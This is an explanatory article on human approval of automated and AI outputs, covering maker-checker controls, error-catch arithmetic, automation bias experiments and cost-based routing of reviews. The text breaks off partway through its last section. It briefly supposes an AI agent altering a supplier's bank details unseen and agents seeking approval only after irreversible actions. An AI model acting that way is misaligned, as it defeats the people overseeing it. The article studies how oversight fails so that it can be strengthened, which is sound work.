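# Failures of human approval of automated outputs: financial losses, compliance breaches and the response of regulators

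## What a human approval step is meant to do

An approval step holds something that software has prepared, such as a payment, court filing, insurance decision or drug specification, until a named person releases or rejects it. Banks have long required one person to approve what another has entered, and many organisations now treat AI output the same way. Human review or approval is the safeguard that people most often propose for AI where mistakes are costly, according to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing.

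In a typical case, accounting software reads a supplier's invoice, matches it to an order and prepares a transfer of £4,200. The transfer is an *automated output*, meaning anything a program or AI system produces that will have an effect once someone releases it. It appears in a queue on a clerk's screen with the supplier's name, the account number and the amount. When the clerk presses "approve", the bank sends the money. A mistake takes a minute to fix before approval, but afterwards somebody has to get the money back.

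Business banking services offer approval steps as a standard setting. Bank of Scotland's business help page *Online payment control* describes two versions. In one, a second user must approve any payment above the first user's limit. In the other, two or three users must approve every payment. Citi calls the person who creates the request the maker and the person who approves it the checker. The rule that these must be different people is called *maker-checker*, or the four-eyes principle. According to Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle*, the rule guards against honest mistakes and insider fraud, and the second person must be independent and competent.

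Under maker-checker, two people look at a payment, and one of them presumably knows why it exists. When software prepares the payment, the clerk approving it may be the only person who ever sees it, and the clerk sees the software's answer before forming one. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes two ways to involve two people in a decision. They can work in sequence, with the second reviewing the first one's decision, or in parallel, with each judging without knowledge of the other's view. It describes the parallel arrangement as better at keeping the first judgement from influencing the second. An approval queue works in sequence, so it leaves room for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own knowledge or contrary evidence.

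Regulators and software companies usually call a human approval step a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person reviews individual outputs before they take effect, but they use the term loosely. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Key terms*, an Australian government glossary, reserves it for systems in which a human reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision, and uses "human on the loop" for a system that runs by itself under general supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also counts people who only give feedback or label data, so a company can truthfully advertise a human in the loop in this wider sense without having an approval step.

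The difference matters more with an *AI agent*, an AI system that uses other software to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes a range of arrangements: a person may approve every action, only significant steps such as making a payment, or only critical ones such as a payment above a set amount, or may just observe while the agent works. All but the last include an approval step, but as approvals become less frequent, the clerk sees less of what led up to each one. If the agent changed the supplier's account number three steps earlier, the payment screen shows the new number with no sign of the change.

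### Three purposes

Organisations have people approve automated outputs for three reasons. Approvers are meant to catch errors, such as a duplicated invoice, an extra zero or an account that belongs to someone else. Approval also makes a named person responsible, so that an auditor or an angry supplier knows whom to ask. In some fields, the law requires human approval.

The duty of human oversight takes several forms. According to Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems and to be able to detect and address anomalies. Human review has two roles in UK data protection law, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils. It determines whether a decision counts as "solely automated", which has its own rules, and it is also a compliance task in itself. In drug manufacturing, American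 regulators have sent a first warning letter about AI.

An approval step can give an organisation a responsible person and legal paperwork without catching any errors. Suppose a clerk approves all 1,000 payments in the day's queue without reading them. This is *rubber-stamping*, which means approving something without the examination that the approval is supposed to certify. The log records a name and time for every payment, so an inspector who checks only whether somebody approved each one will find no problem, even though every wrong payment has gone out.

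Some legal rules require more than a record of approval. The EU guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) require oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and they bar organisations from avoiding the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". Under such a rule, the clerk's practice of approving without reading also breaches the duty. But the breach is not obvious from the log, so it may be discovered only after someone has been harmed and asked questions.

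An approval step can also make someone responsible in name only. Green (2022), writing about algorithms in government, argues that human oversight policies create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies shirk accountability for the harm their systems cause. The approver then becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame without having had real control. Having to answer for a wrong payment can give a clerk a reason to read it, but only if the organisation also gives the clerk time to read and power to refuse. EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention, calls for failures to prompt a search for root causes in the whole system rather than the scapegoating of whoever pressed the button.

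### Counting the errors that get through

Whether the step catches errors is a matter of arithmetic:

escaped errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The *error rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong before review. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. An *escaped error* is a wrong output that the reviewer approved and that took effect.

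Suppose the software prepares 1,000 payments a day, 2% of them are wrong, and the clerk catches 60% of the wrong ones. Of the 20 wrong payments each day, the clerk stops 12 and 8 go through. Over 250 working days, 2,000 wrong payments go through, each with an approver's name on it. The 60% is an illustrative assumption, and measured catch rates vary a good deal.

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly stops. If the clerk in the example had a false alarm rate of 5%, the day would look like this:

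| | Clerk stops | Clerk releases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong payments | 12 | 8 |
| 980 correct payments | 49 | 931 |

The clerk would stop 61 payments, 49 of which were correct, and those 49 suppliers would wait for their money. A catch rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate, because a clerk who rejected every payment would catch every error.

Naito uses the same formula for institutions that review what outsiders submit, and *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies a version of it to a worker who checks an AI system's draft. Naito concludes from the formula that the institution sees only the errors its reviewers detect. In the payment example, the manager sees 12 stops a day. That is consistent with a 2% error rate and a 60% catch rate, but also with a 10% error rate and a 12% catch rate, in which case 88 wrong payments go out every day. The manager cannot tell from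 the approval log which is the case, so someone has to find out by other means how many errors there were.

The formula can also mislead because its terms are not independent. Naito points out that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a larger share of those that remain. Halving the error rate to 1% would cut the escaped errors from 8 to 4 a day if the clerk's catch rate stayed at 60%. If the catch rate fell to 20% because the clerk saw so few errors, 8 wrong payments a day would still go out, as many as before the software improved.

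Volume affects the catch rate in a similar way. Naito reasons that review is real only if reviewers have enough time to give every output the time it needs. At one minute each, 1,000 payments take 16 hours and 40 minutes to review, but a lone clerk working eight hours without breaks has just under 29 seconds for each. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* makes the stronger claim that general-purpose AI cannot deliver both the promised savings and meaningful oversight, because oversight takes up the time that adoption was supposed to free. This seems right for a long analysis whose reviewer must redo the thinking. It is less convincing for a payment, because comparing an account number with a trusted record takes far less time than preparing the transfer.

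The formula weighs all errors equally, so a misspelt reference and a transfer to a fraudster each add one to the total. Lijo proposes putting a cost on each escaped defect, and notes that the person who bears it is often not the person who saved time on the checking. The count also leaves out anything that never enters the queue. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal AI, separates errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft leaves out. A reviewer can check the citation against a database, but can find the missing precedent only by redoing the research, because nothing in the draft points to it. Similarly, if the software fails to pick up a supplier's invoice, the clerk will not find it among the payments on the screen, however carefully they read them.

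### Four ways an approval step fails

When a wrong payment goes out under a clerk's name, one of four things has usually happened: nobody reviewed it, the review was nominal, the clerk reviewed it but missed the error, or the clerk saw the error but could not or did not stop the payment. The log may look the same in every case, but the fixes have little in common, so it helps to find out which one happened before ordering more training.

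An approval step can exist without anyone reviewing the output. An agent can cause this by asking for approval too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes a request that arrives after an irreversible action as notification rather than control. Reviewers can also cause it by skipping cases. Some employers that use software to score job applicants told the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose candidates by hand. However, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the lower-scoring applicants. For those applicants, managers were rubber-stamping the score or, in some cases, not intervening at all.

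In a nominal review, or rubber-stamping, a person approves the output without properly checking it. The cause is often the number of approvals required. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks approval of each decision as the strongest form of human control and also the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, who stop paying attention to what they are approving after enough prompts. Nominal review can even look efficient to a manager who measures only time. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI-drafted brief. One checks it against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six.

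A reviewer can also work honestly and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in hidden ways. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. Some ran generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault, and some had that evidence but misread it. The study was small, and programming is very different from accounts payable, but the result weakens a common defence of approval steps, that the approver was sure. Automation bias is partly this kind of failure. A clerk may half remember paying a supplier last week but approve another transfer because the software has matched it to an invoice.

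Finally, the reviewer may see the error and the output may take effect anyway. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) says that people who supervise an agent must be able both to find unwanted behaviour and to react to it effectively. A reviewer can easily have the first ability without the second. The screen may offer no way to reject the output. The reviewer may also hesitate, as the EDPS describes, for fear of the consequences of overruling a system that later turns out to have been right. Or a superior may forbid the reviewer to overrule the system. In an example from the EDPS, advisers in Poland's public employment service had formal authority to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from using it. The catch rate counts only the errors that a reviewer stops or corrects, so an adviser who spots every mistake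 but is not allowed to overrule any has a catch rate of zero.

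## How many errors reviewers catch, and what lowers the number

The 60% catch rate in the payment example was an assumption. Researchers measure real catch rates by putting known errors into a spreadsheet, a manuscript or an AI draft and counting how many reviewers find. In these experiments, people working alone have caught anywhere from under a quarter of the errors to nearly nine in ten.

### Counts from planted errors

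Checking spreadsheets is probably the closest task to the work of a payments desk that researchers have studied. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 undergraduates a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and tried to stop them from hurrying. Working alone, they caught 63% of the errors, and they were overconfident about how well they had done.

In a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, reviewers caught 56% of the errors in a spreadsheet. Certified public accountants found only slightly more than MBA students, and experienced spreadsheet users found no more than inexperienced ones. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) reports these results alongside experiments on program code, in which individuals usually caught 40% of the defects or fewer. In one, by Johnson and Tjahjono, individuals caught 23%. The reviewers in all these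 experiments were inspecting the material closely. In offices, a colleague more often checks whether a spreadsheet looks reasonable, and Panko knew of no evidence that this substantially reduces errors or even catches the most serious ones.

Reviewers of a scientific paper have to judge an argument as well as check figures, and they caught fewer errors. Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the BMJ, a medical journal, was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. According to the BMJ, 221 responded. The median reviewer spotted two errors, nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none. Some reviewers may have noticed errors that they did not think worth mentioning. Reviewers who had to sign their reports found no more errors than the rest. This suggests that recording approvers' names in a log may not make them more careful, although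 a clerk who may have to answer for a lost £4,200 has more at stake than a journal reviewer.

People who check AI drafts have done about as badly. In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained a false statement or a potentially harmful omission. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each one, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) gives a range of 13 to 15, so the catch rate was 25% to 35%, depending on the draft. All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error in it, as Medical Economics reported, yet 75% of the group considered the drafts safe. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. In many other cases, then,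 they edited the draft but left the error in, so an edit is weak evidence that somebody checked the draft.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how often reviewers catch errors planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos alone on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, using a five-point scale. They then saw the AI system's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI scores by at least two points, producing 26 valid planted errors. The reviewers knew that the system could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. They disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for a gap of two points to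 41% for three and 55% for four.

The experts revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. The low rate after planted errors is partly reassuring, because keeping one's own score is often the right response to a wrong one from a machine. But the experts only had to record disagreement, not block anything, so the 44% may overstate what they would have stopped. Dong and colleagues had also discarded planted errors that a viewer could not verify from the video, so real mistakes may be harder to find. A single researcher, who had seen the AI system's comments, decided which scores were correct.

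Only one of these studies measured paid staff during their ordinary work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) took 50 mammograms that showed cancers and 50 that did not, and over nine months added them to the routine screening work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. None of the radiologists reported recognising an added case. They caught 70% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 20% of the normal mammograms.

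The last column below applies each catch rate to the 20 wrong payments a day in the earlier example. It shows the scale of the differences and does not predict how many a payments clerk would catch.

| Reviewers, each working alone | What they checked | Catch rate | Wrong payments released out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inspectors | Program code | 23% | 15 |
| Journal reviewers | A medical paper | 25% (median) | 15 |
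| Primary care physicians | AI replies to patients | 25–35% | 13–15 |
| People with teaching experience | AI ratings of videos | 44% | 11 |
| Accountants and MBA students | A spreadsheet | 56% | 9 |
| Undergraduates | A spreadsheet | 63% | 7 |
| Radiologists at work | Mammograms | 70% | 6 |

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Nine months after the end of the first phase, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing that it was an experiment. Half of the images showed cancer, compared with about 1% of those read in the clinic, including the inserted cases. The catch rate rose from 70% to 88%. The false alarm rate also rose, from 20% to 27%, though that difference could be due to chance. All six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

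Evans and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how rarely cancer appears in screening. The two settings differed in other ways, as they acknowledge, but they argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Laboratory experiments can vary rarity alone. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes the best-known one, in which Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search images for a target and changed only how often it appeared:

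| Share of images with a target | Targets missed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 93% |
| 10% | 16% | 84% |
| 1% | 30% | 70% |

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Cox (2026) gives the usual explanation in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Wanting stronger evidence makes some sense, because most alarms can be false when targets are rare. If 10 of 1,000 mammograms show cancer and radiologists work at the rates that Evans and colleagues measured in the clinic, they will flag 7 cancers and 198 healthy women, so about 97% of their alarms will be false. A clerk who wrongly flagged payments that often would soon get complaints from suppliers, and would probably learn to let doubtful payments through.

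Because people become more reluctant to raise an alarm, they usually raise fewer false alarms as well as catching fewer errors. A clerk who stops fewer good payments may simply be stopping fewer payments of any kind, good or bad, but a manager may take this as a sign that the clerk is improving.

Some misses happen because people who have pressed "no target" hundreds of times may press it again before they can stop themselves, and a clerk who repeatedly presses "approve" can make the same slip. An undo button would help with these slips but not with other misses, because Kunar notes that people still miss rare targets more often than common ones when they can correct their slips.

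Naito's warning that reviewers miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer therefore has experimental support. More accurate software would still reduce the number of errors that reviewers miss, at least at the miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues measured. In 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 10%, reviewers would miss 16 of the 100 errors. At an error rate of 1%, they would miss 3 of the 10. Total errors would fall by 90%, but missed errors would fall by only about 81%.

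The rarity of each kind of error also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes research in which people played a game that involved looking for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A payments clerk might see a duplicated invoice every morning and a fraudulently altered bank account once in 10,000 payments. The clerk's good record on duplicates would then be very weak evidence of how likely they are to stop the fraud, which probably costs more.

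### The pull of a wrong suggestion

An approver usually sees the machine's answer and finds it hard to ignore, whereas a radiologist who reads a mammogram unaided has only the image.

The clearest measurement comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images, with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

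| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group graded more than half of the images wrongly when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI system was simulated. For the same reason, the experiment is less dated than most AI research. It measured how people respond to advice they think comes from a machine, which better models do not directly change, although they do change how often the advice is wrong. In the experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, so these radiologists had more reason to be suspicious than users of a good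 product would have.

Training in the use of AI can improve physicians' diagnoses, but it does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors. The other received suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors, and it scored significantly lower. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a talk at KAUST, a Saudi university, puts the drop in accuracy at 14 percentage points. It also mentions an earlier trial in which AI training improved diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points.

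The lower scores in the Pakistani trial may reflect the loss of good advice as much as harm from bad advice, because the comparison group had correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below baseline. If that holds more widely, an approver who sees a wrong output can do worse than one who works without any output. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Explanations do not reliably help, according to the review, and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

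People also take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. Kunar trained students to find cancers in mammograms on which a computer had marked suspicious areas. The students missed the fewest cancers when the mark was in the right place, more when it was in the wrong place, and the most when there was no mark. Many payment systems flag suspicious transfers in a similar way, and a clerk may assume the software has cleared any payment it did not flag.

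Reviewers seem to resist wrong suggestions better when they make up their own minds first. In Kunar's second experiment, students sometimes saw the marks with the image and sometimes only after giving a first answer. They missed fewer cancers when the marks came second, especially if a mark was wrong, and raised no more false alarms. This worked only because everybody had to look at the marks. When Kunar let students choose whether to see them, they did so in 34% of cases. They then missed 32% of cancers, against 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but raised fewer false alarms.

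People can be careless on a first look if they know that a computer check will follow. Du-Crow and colleagues, whose work Kunar describes, tracked eye movements and found that people examined less of the image when a computer check was coming than when none was. So hiding the software's answer until the clerk has entered their own will help only if the clerk takes that first answer seriously. The experts in the EduPanel study scored every video before seeing the AI scores. That may be one reason they so rarely changed their ratings to match the planted errors, though the study had no group that saw the AI scores first.

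### What a second checker adds

When a wrong payment gets through, the obvious remedy is to have another person check. The gain depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses the second reviewer can find:

combined catch rate = first catch rate + (1 − first catch rate) × share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches

If the first reviewer catches 60% of errors and the second catches 60% of the remainder, together they catch 84%. About 3 of the 20 wrong payments a day then go out, compared with 8 under one reviewer. But if the second reviewer catches only 20% of what the first missed, they catch 68% together, and between 6 and 7 wrong payments go out. In that case, paying for a second review of every payment stops fewer than two extra errors a day.

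The first figure assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently of each other. Panko's 1999 experiment shows that this assumption can be far from true. The students inspected a spreadsheet alone, then again in groups of three. Three independent reviewers who each catch 63% of errors should together catch 95%, because the chance that all three miss an error is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%. The groups caught 83%. Panko found that they only pooled the errors their members had already found alone, and one group left out an error that a member had found.

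The pattern is similar for program code, but reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. In the Johnson and Tjahjono experiment, individuals caught 23% of the planted errors. At that rate, three independent inspectors should have caught 54%, but the average team of three caught 44%.

Extra reviewers clearly helped in both experiments, but less than the multiplication suggests, because some errors are hard for everybody. If one person overlooks a cost that is missing from a spreadsheet, the next person probably will too, since neither has an entry to check. In the EduPanel study, the narrator of a biology video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they rated the video alone, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge. The AI system flagged the mistake. When none of the reviewers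 knows the relevant fact, adding another will probably not help.

Some misses are closer to random. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, describe a simple task in which people look for a letter T among Ls and miss 5% to 10% of the targets. Missing a T once tended not to change the chance of missing it again, so a second look should find most of the missed ones. But people miss some targets repeatedly. For one kind of display, *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that people missed the same target twice 12.8% of the time, when chance predicted 6.8%. Payment errors probably include both kinds. A clerk who is briefly distracted may miss a duplicated invoice that a colleague would notice. But if a fraudster has sent a convincing letter with new bank details, both clerks will compare the payment with the same letter and approve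 it.

In an approval queue, the second reviewer's task is also harder because the first reviewer has already removed some of the errors. In the earlier example, the first clerk released 931 correct payments and 8 wrong ones, so the second clerk would face an error rate of about 0.85%, down from 2%. Because of the low-prevalence effect, the second clerk should miss a larger share of the errors, even without being told that a colleague has already approved the payment. The first clerk may also check less carefully, knowing that somebody else will look, much as people did when a computer check was to follow.

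Double review can still help. Kunar cites experiments in which pairs of observers missed fewer rare targets than people working alone. Two people who read the same mammogram together became better at telling cancers from normal tissue, while those who read it separately became more willing to report a rare target. The UK has used double reading in breast screening, and analysts judged it cost-effective there, although growing patient numbers may make it hard to sustain.

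For payments, a second reviewer is likely to add most if they work from different evidence, because two clerks who look at the same screen both lack any information it leaves out. One clerk could compare the invoice with the order while another checks the bank account against a record that the supplier confirmed by telephone. Neither should see the other's decision before making their own, which is the parallel arrangement that the EDPS prefers.

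### From volunteers to paid staff

Most participants in these experiments were students, or professionals working on invented cases. They knew that their mistakes would not cost anyone money or make anyone ill, so one might expect paid staff to do better.

The radiologists' results give little support to the hope that experts miss fewer rare targets. At a prevalence of about 1%, they missed 30% of cancers during their normal work, the same share of targets that people missed in the laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. The tasks were different, so the match could be a coincidence, but it supports the assumption behind Kunar's work with students that experts and novices search in much the same way. Expertise had a clearer effect on automation bias, since very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones.

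In some respects, real approvers have a harder job than the volunteers. Panko's students knew they were looking for errors, and they had eight to find in one spreadsheet. A clerk may approve hundreds of correct payments before a wrong one comes up without warning. Approvers also face deadlines, and Panko's review shows that inspectors who work faster find fewer errors.

Approvers also have some advantages. A clerk who has paid the same supplier for years may notice an odd amount that no volunteer would question, and many payment errors are easier to verify than a diagnosis. Reviewing less material at a time seems to help. Panko cites Barnard and Price, who reported that code inspectors found 72% more errors when they worked on smaller modules.

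General training in how to review has a weaker record. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines four randomised trials with 616 journal reviewers and finds that training did not improve their reports. The trials varied widely and measured the quality of the reports rather than the number of errors caught. Practice on actual errors may be more promising. Evans and colleagues mention laboratory work in which people responded differently when they saw a burst of images with many targets just before searching for rare ones. They also suggest that hospitals could routinely use inserted cases for quality control, which would show how many cancers their radiologists miss.

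No payments clerks or lawyers took part in any of these experiments, so an organisation would have to measure its own catch rate to know it. Until then, based on these results, about 30% is a reasonable starting assumption for AI-written text in which anything might be wrong. A rate of 70% is possible for one familiar kind of fault that trained specialists look for every day, but 6 of the 20 wrong payments would still go out.

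## Choosing which outputs need approval and how long a review should take

Whether a review is worth paying for depends on the catch rate, on how often outputs are wrong and on what a wrong one costs. A review pays for itself when

error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of the review

In the earlier payment example, the error rate is 2% and reviewers catch 60% of errors. If a three-minute review costs $3 in staff time and each wrong payment costs the company $500, the average review saves $6 (0.02 × 0.60 × $500), twice what it costs. If each wrong payment costs only $100, the average review saves $1.20, so the company loses $1.80 on each review. The break-even loss is $250 per wrong payment. A manager who cannot put an exact figure on a wrong payment can often still tell whether it costs more or less than that.

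Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, restates the rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile only if its cost plus the loss from any remaining errors is lower than the expected loss from accepting the output unchecked. No single cut-off suits every field in a document, because a misread letter in a description rarely matters, while reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 does.

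Some versions of the rule, such as the one in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), assume that reviewers are always right. That would put the break-even loss in the payment example at $150, and a company that used this figure would lose money by reviewing any class of payment with a loss between $150 and $250. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) counts both misses and false alarms. If the clerk wrongly stops 5% of correct payments and each one costs $10 to sort out, false alarms add 49 cents to the cost of the average review, and the break-even loss rises to about $291.

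### What to count as the loss

*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a letter to the editor of Singapore's *Business Times*, lists four factors that should decide which actions of a bank's AI agent need a person: customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. All four fit into the break-even rule.

The loss is often quite different from the amount on the screen. A company that pays an honest supplier £4,200 twice may get the money back with a phone call, but it will probably never recover £4,200 paid to a fraudster. Harm to customers can also make the total loss much larger than the organisation's own. A bank that wrongly rejects a loan forgoes some interest, while the applicant may lose a house. If the bank enters only its own loss in the formula, it will review too little.

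Greater uncertainty means a higher error rate, which lowers the break-even loss. If 10% of payments to recently changed bank accounts are wrong, the break-even loss for those payments drops to $50, and nearly all of them are worth reviewing. This is consistent with the letter's examples, in which a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty may need human judgement, whereas an agent that assembles documents within tight permissions may not.

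### Five ways to route outputs

An organisation can have people approve every output, approve only those above a set level of value or risk, check a random sample, or review what software flags. It can also replace the approver with a fixed limit. To compare the options that use a reviewer, suppose that the day's 1,000 payments include 900 that would each cost $100 if wrong and 100 that would each cost $2,000. In each group, 2% of payments are wrong, and under every option reviewers catch 60% of the wrong payments they check.

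| What the clerk reviews | Cost of review | Loss prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 payments | $3,000 | $3,480 | $480 |
| The 100 large payments | $300 | $2,400 | $2,100 |
| 100 payments at random | $300 | $348 | $48 |
| 100 flagged payments, including 80% of the wrong ones | $300 | $2,784 | $2,484 |

Reviewing everything makes a small profit overall here, but the company loses money on the small payments because it spends $2,700 on checking them and saves only $1,080. The case for reviewing everything is strongest when every output can do serious harm, when the law requires it, or when nobody yet knows which outputs are likely to be wrong.

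A value threshold is easy to apply and explain, and an auditor can check that the company applied it. But anyone who knows the threshold can stay below it, for example by splitting one invoice into three. A threshold based on the expected saving from review is harder to evade. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that an organisation with a fixed number of reviews should use them on the outputs where review saves the most, and that each further review then saves less than the last. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that the riskiest output is not always the best one to review, because the reviewer may be unable to fix it, for example when a legal draft is missing a precedent.

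Random sampling prevents hardly any losses, but apart from careful review of everything, it is the only one of these options that gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, which every other calculation in this section needs. With a $500 loss, the three-minute review costs more than it saves when the error rate falls below 1%. To justify dropping a review, Lijo uses a standard statistical rule that requires an organisation to check about three divided by the threshold outputs and find no errors. For a threshold of 1%, that means about 300 payments, because a shorter run without errors could too easily be luck. These checks must also be more thorough than a review that misses 40% of errors.

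Flagging does best in the table because the software is assumed to flag 80% of the wrong payments. If it flagged fewer than about 69%, reviewing the large payments would save more. Flagging also has an advantage that the table leaves out, which is that people miss fewer errors when errors are common, and 16 of the 100 payments in the flagged queue are wrong instead of 2. The danger is that nobody looks at the other 900.

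A fixed limit needs no approver. The payment system can refuse any transfer to an account that is not on the list of verified suppliers, or any payment above $500 that an agent makes by itself. A *hard block* like this, which the user cannot dismiss, works as well on the thousandth payment of the day as on the first. But it also stops legitimate payments that break the rule and lets through wrong ones that comply with it, such as a duplicate invoice for $90. It suits cases where the company can state in advance what must never happen. Bank customers may want such limits too. CFi.CN's *麦肯锡警示：银行AI代理成本激增 需聚焦高回报部署* (2026), a short Chinese news item about a McKinsey survey, reports that 72% of AI users would let a bank's agent carry out a financial task, with $500 as the most it could approve alone.

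### Flags, searches and food benefits

The most detailed comparison of flagged review with other kinds of review is a simulation from November 2026. It concerns SNAP, the American programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate (the total overpaid and underpaid as a share of all benefits) is 6% or more. This gives states a strong reason to check cases before they pay.

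Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used federal records of errors that auditors had found in random samples of cases, and simulated three ways of catching those errors before payment:

| | How staff find errors | Assumed time and success | Jurisdictions brought below 6%, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based review | A statistical model ranks cases, and staff search chosen parts of each, such as earned income | 10 minutes per part, 50% | 25 |
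| AI-flagged review | AI points to a specific discrepancy, and staff check it | 5 minutes per flag, 80% | 19 |
| Combined review | Staff check flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, then search cases without flags | As above | 26 |

The 27 jurisdictions are those that started at or above 6%. Risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much as combined review where both reached the target.

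AI-flagged review fell short because flags can only point to what is in the file. Software can detect a wage that a caseworker copied incorrectly from a payslip, but not a job that the applicant never mentioned. In California, flags alone quickly brought the error rate below 6%. In Massachusetts, staff ran out of flagged errors while the rate was still above 6%, and could lower it further only by searching other cases. The result depends heavily on which errors are assumed to show up in the file. When Chohlas-Wood varied that assumption, flags alone were enough in anywhere from 14 to all 27 jurisdictions.

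The simulation did not test an AI system, and part of the cost advantage comes from assuming that a flag halves the time a check takes and makes it more likely to succeed. The simulation may also allow too much time for ordinary searches. It allows 20 minutes to check both earned and unearned income, but experienced caseworkers in one state that Chohlas-Wood describes needed less than five. Combined review remained cheaper than risk-based review in most jurisdictions under every alternative assumption that Chohlas-Wood tried, including faster searches, so that finding is more believable than the factor of seven. The comparison required the random samples, in which auditors interview households again and so find income that neither software nor caseworkers knew about.

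### How long to look

The break-even rule takes a three-minute review as given. Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* asks how long a sensible worker would check an AI draft. In the model, checking is a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up the error than the one before:

chance of finding an error within *t* minutes = 1 − e^(−*t*/*k*)

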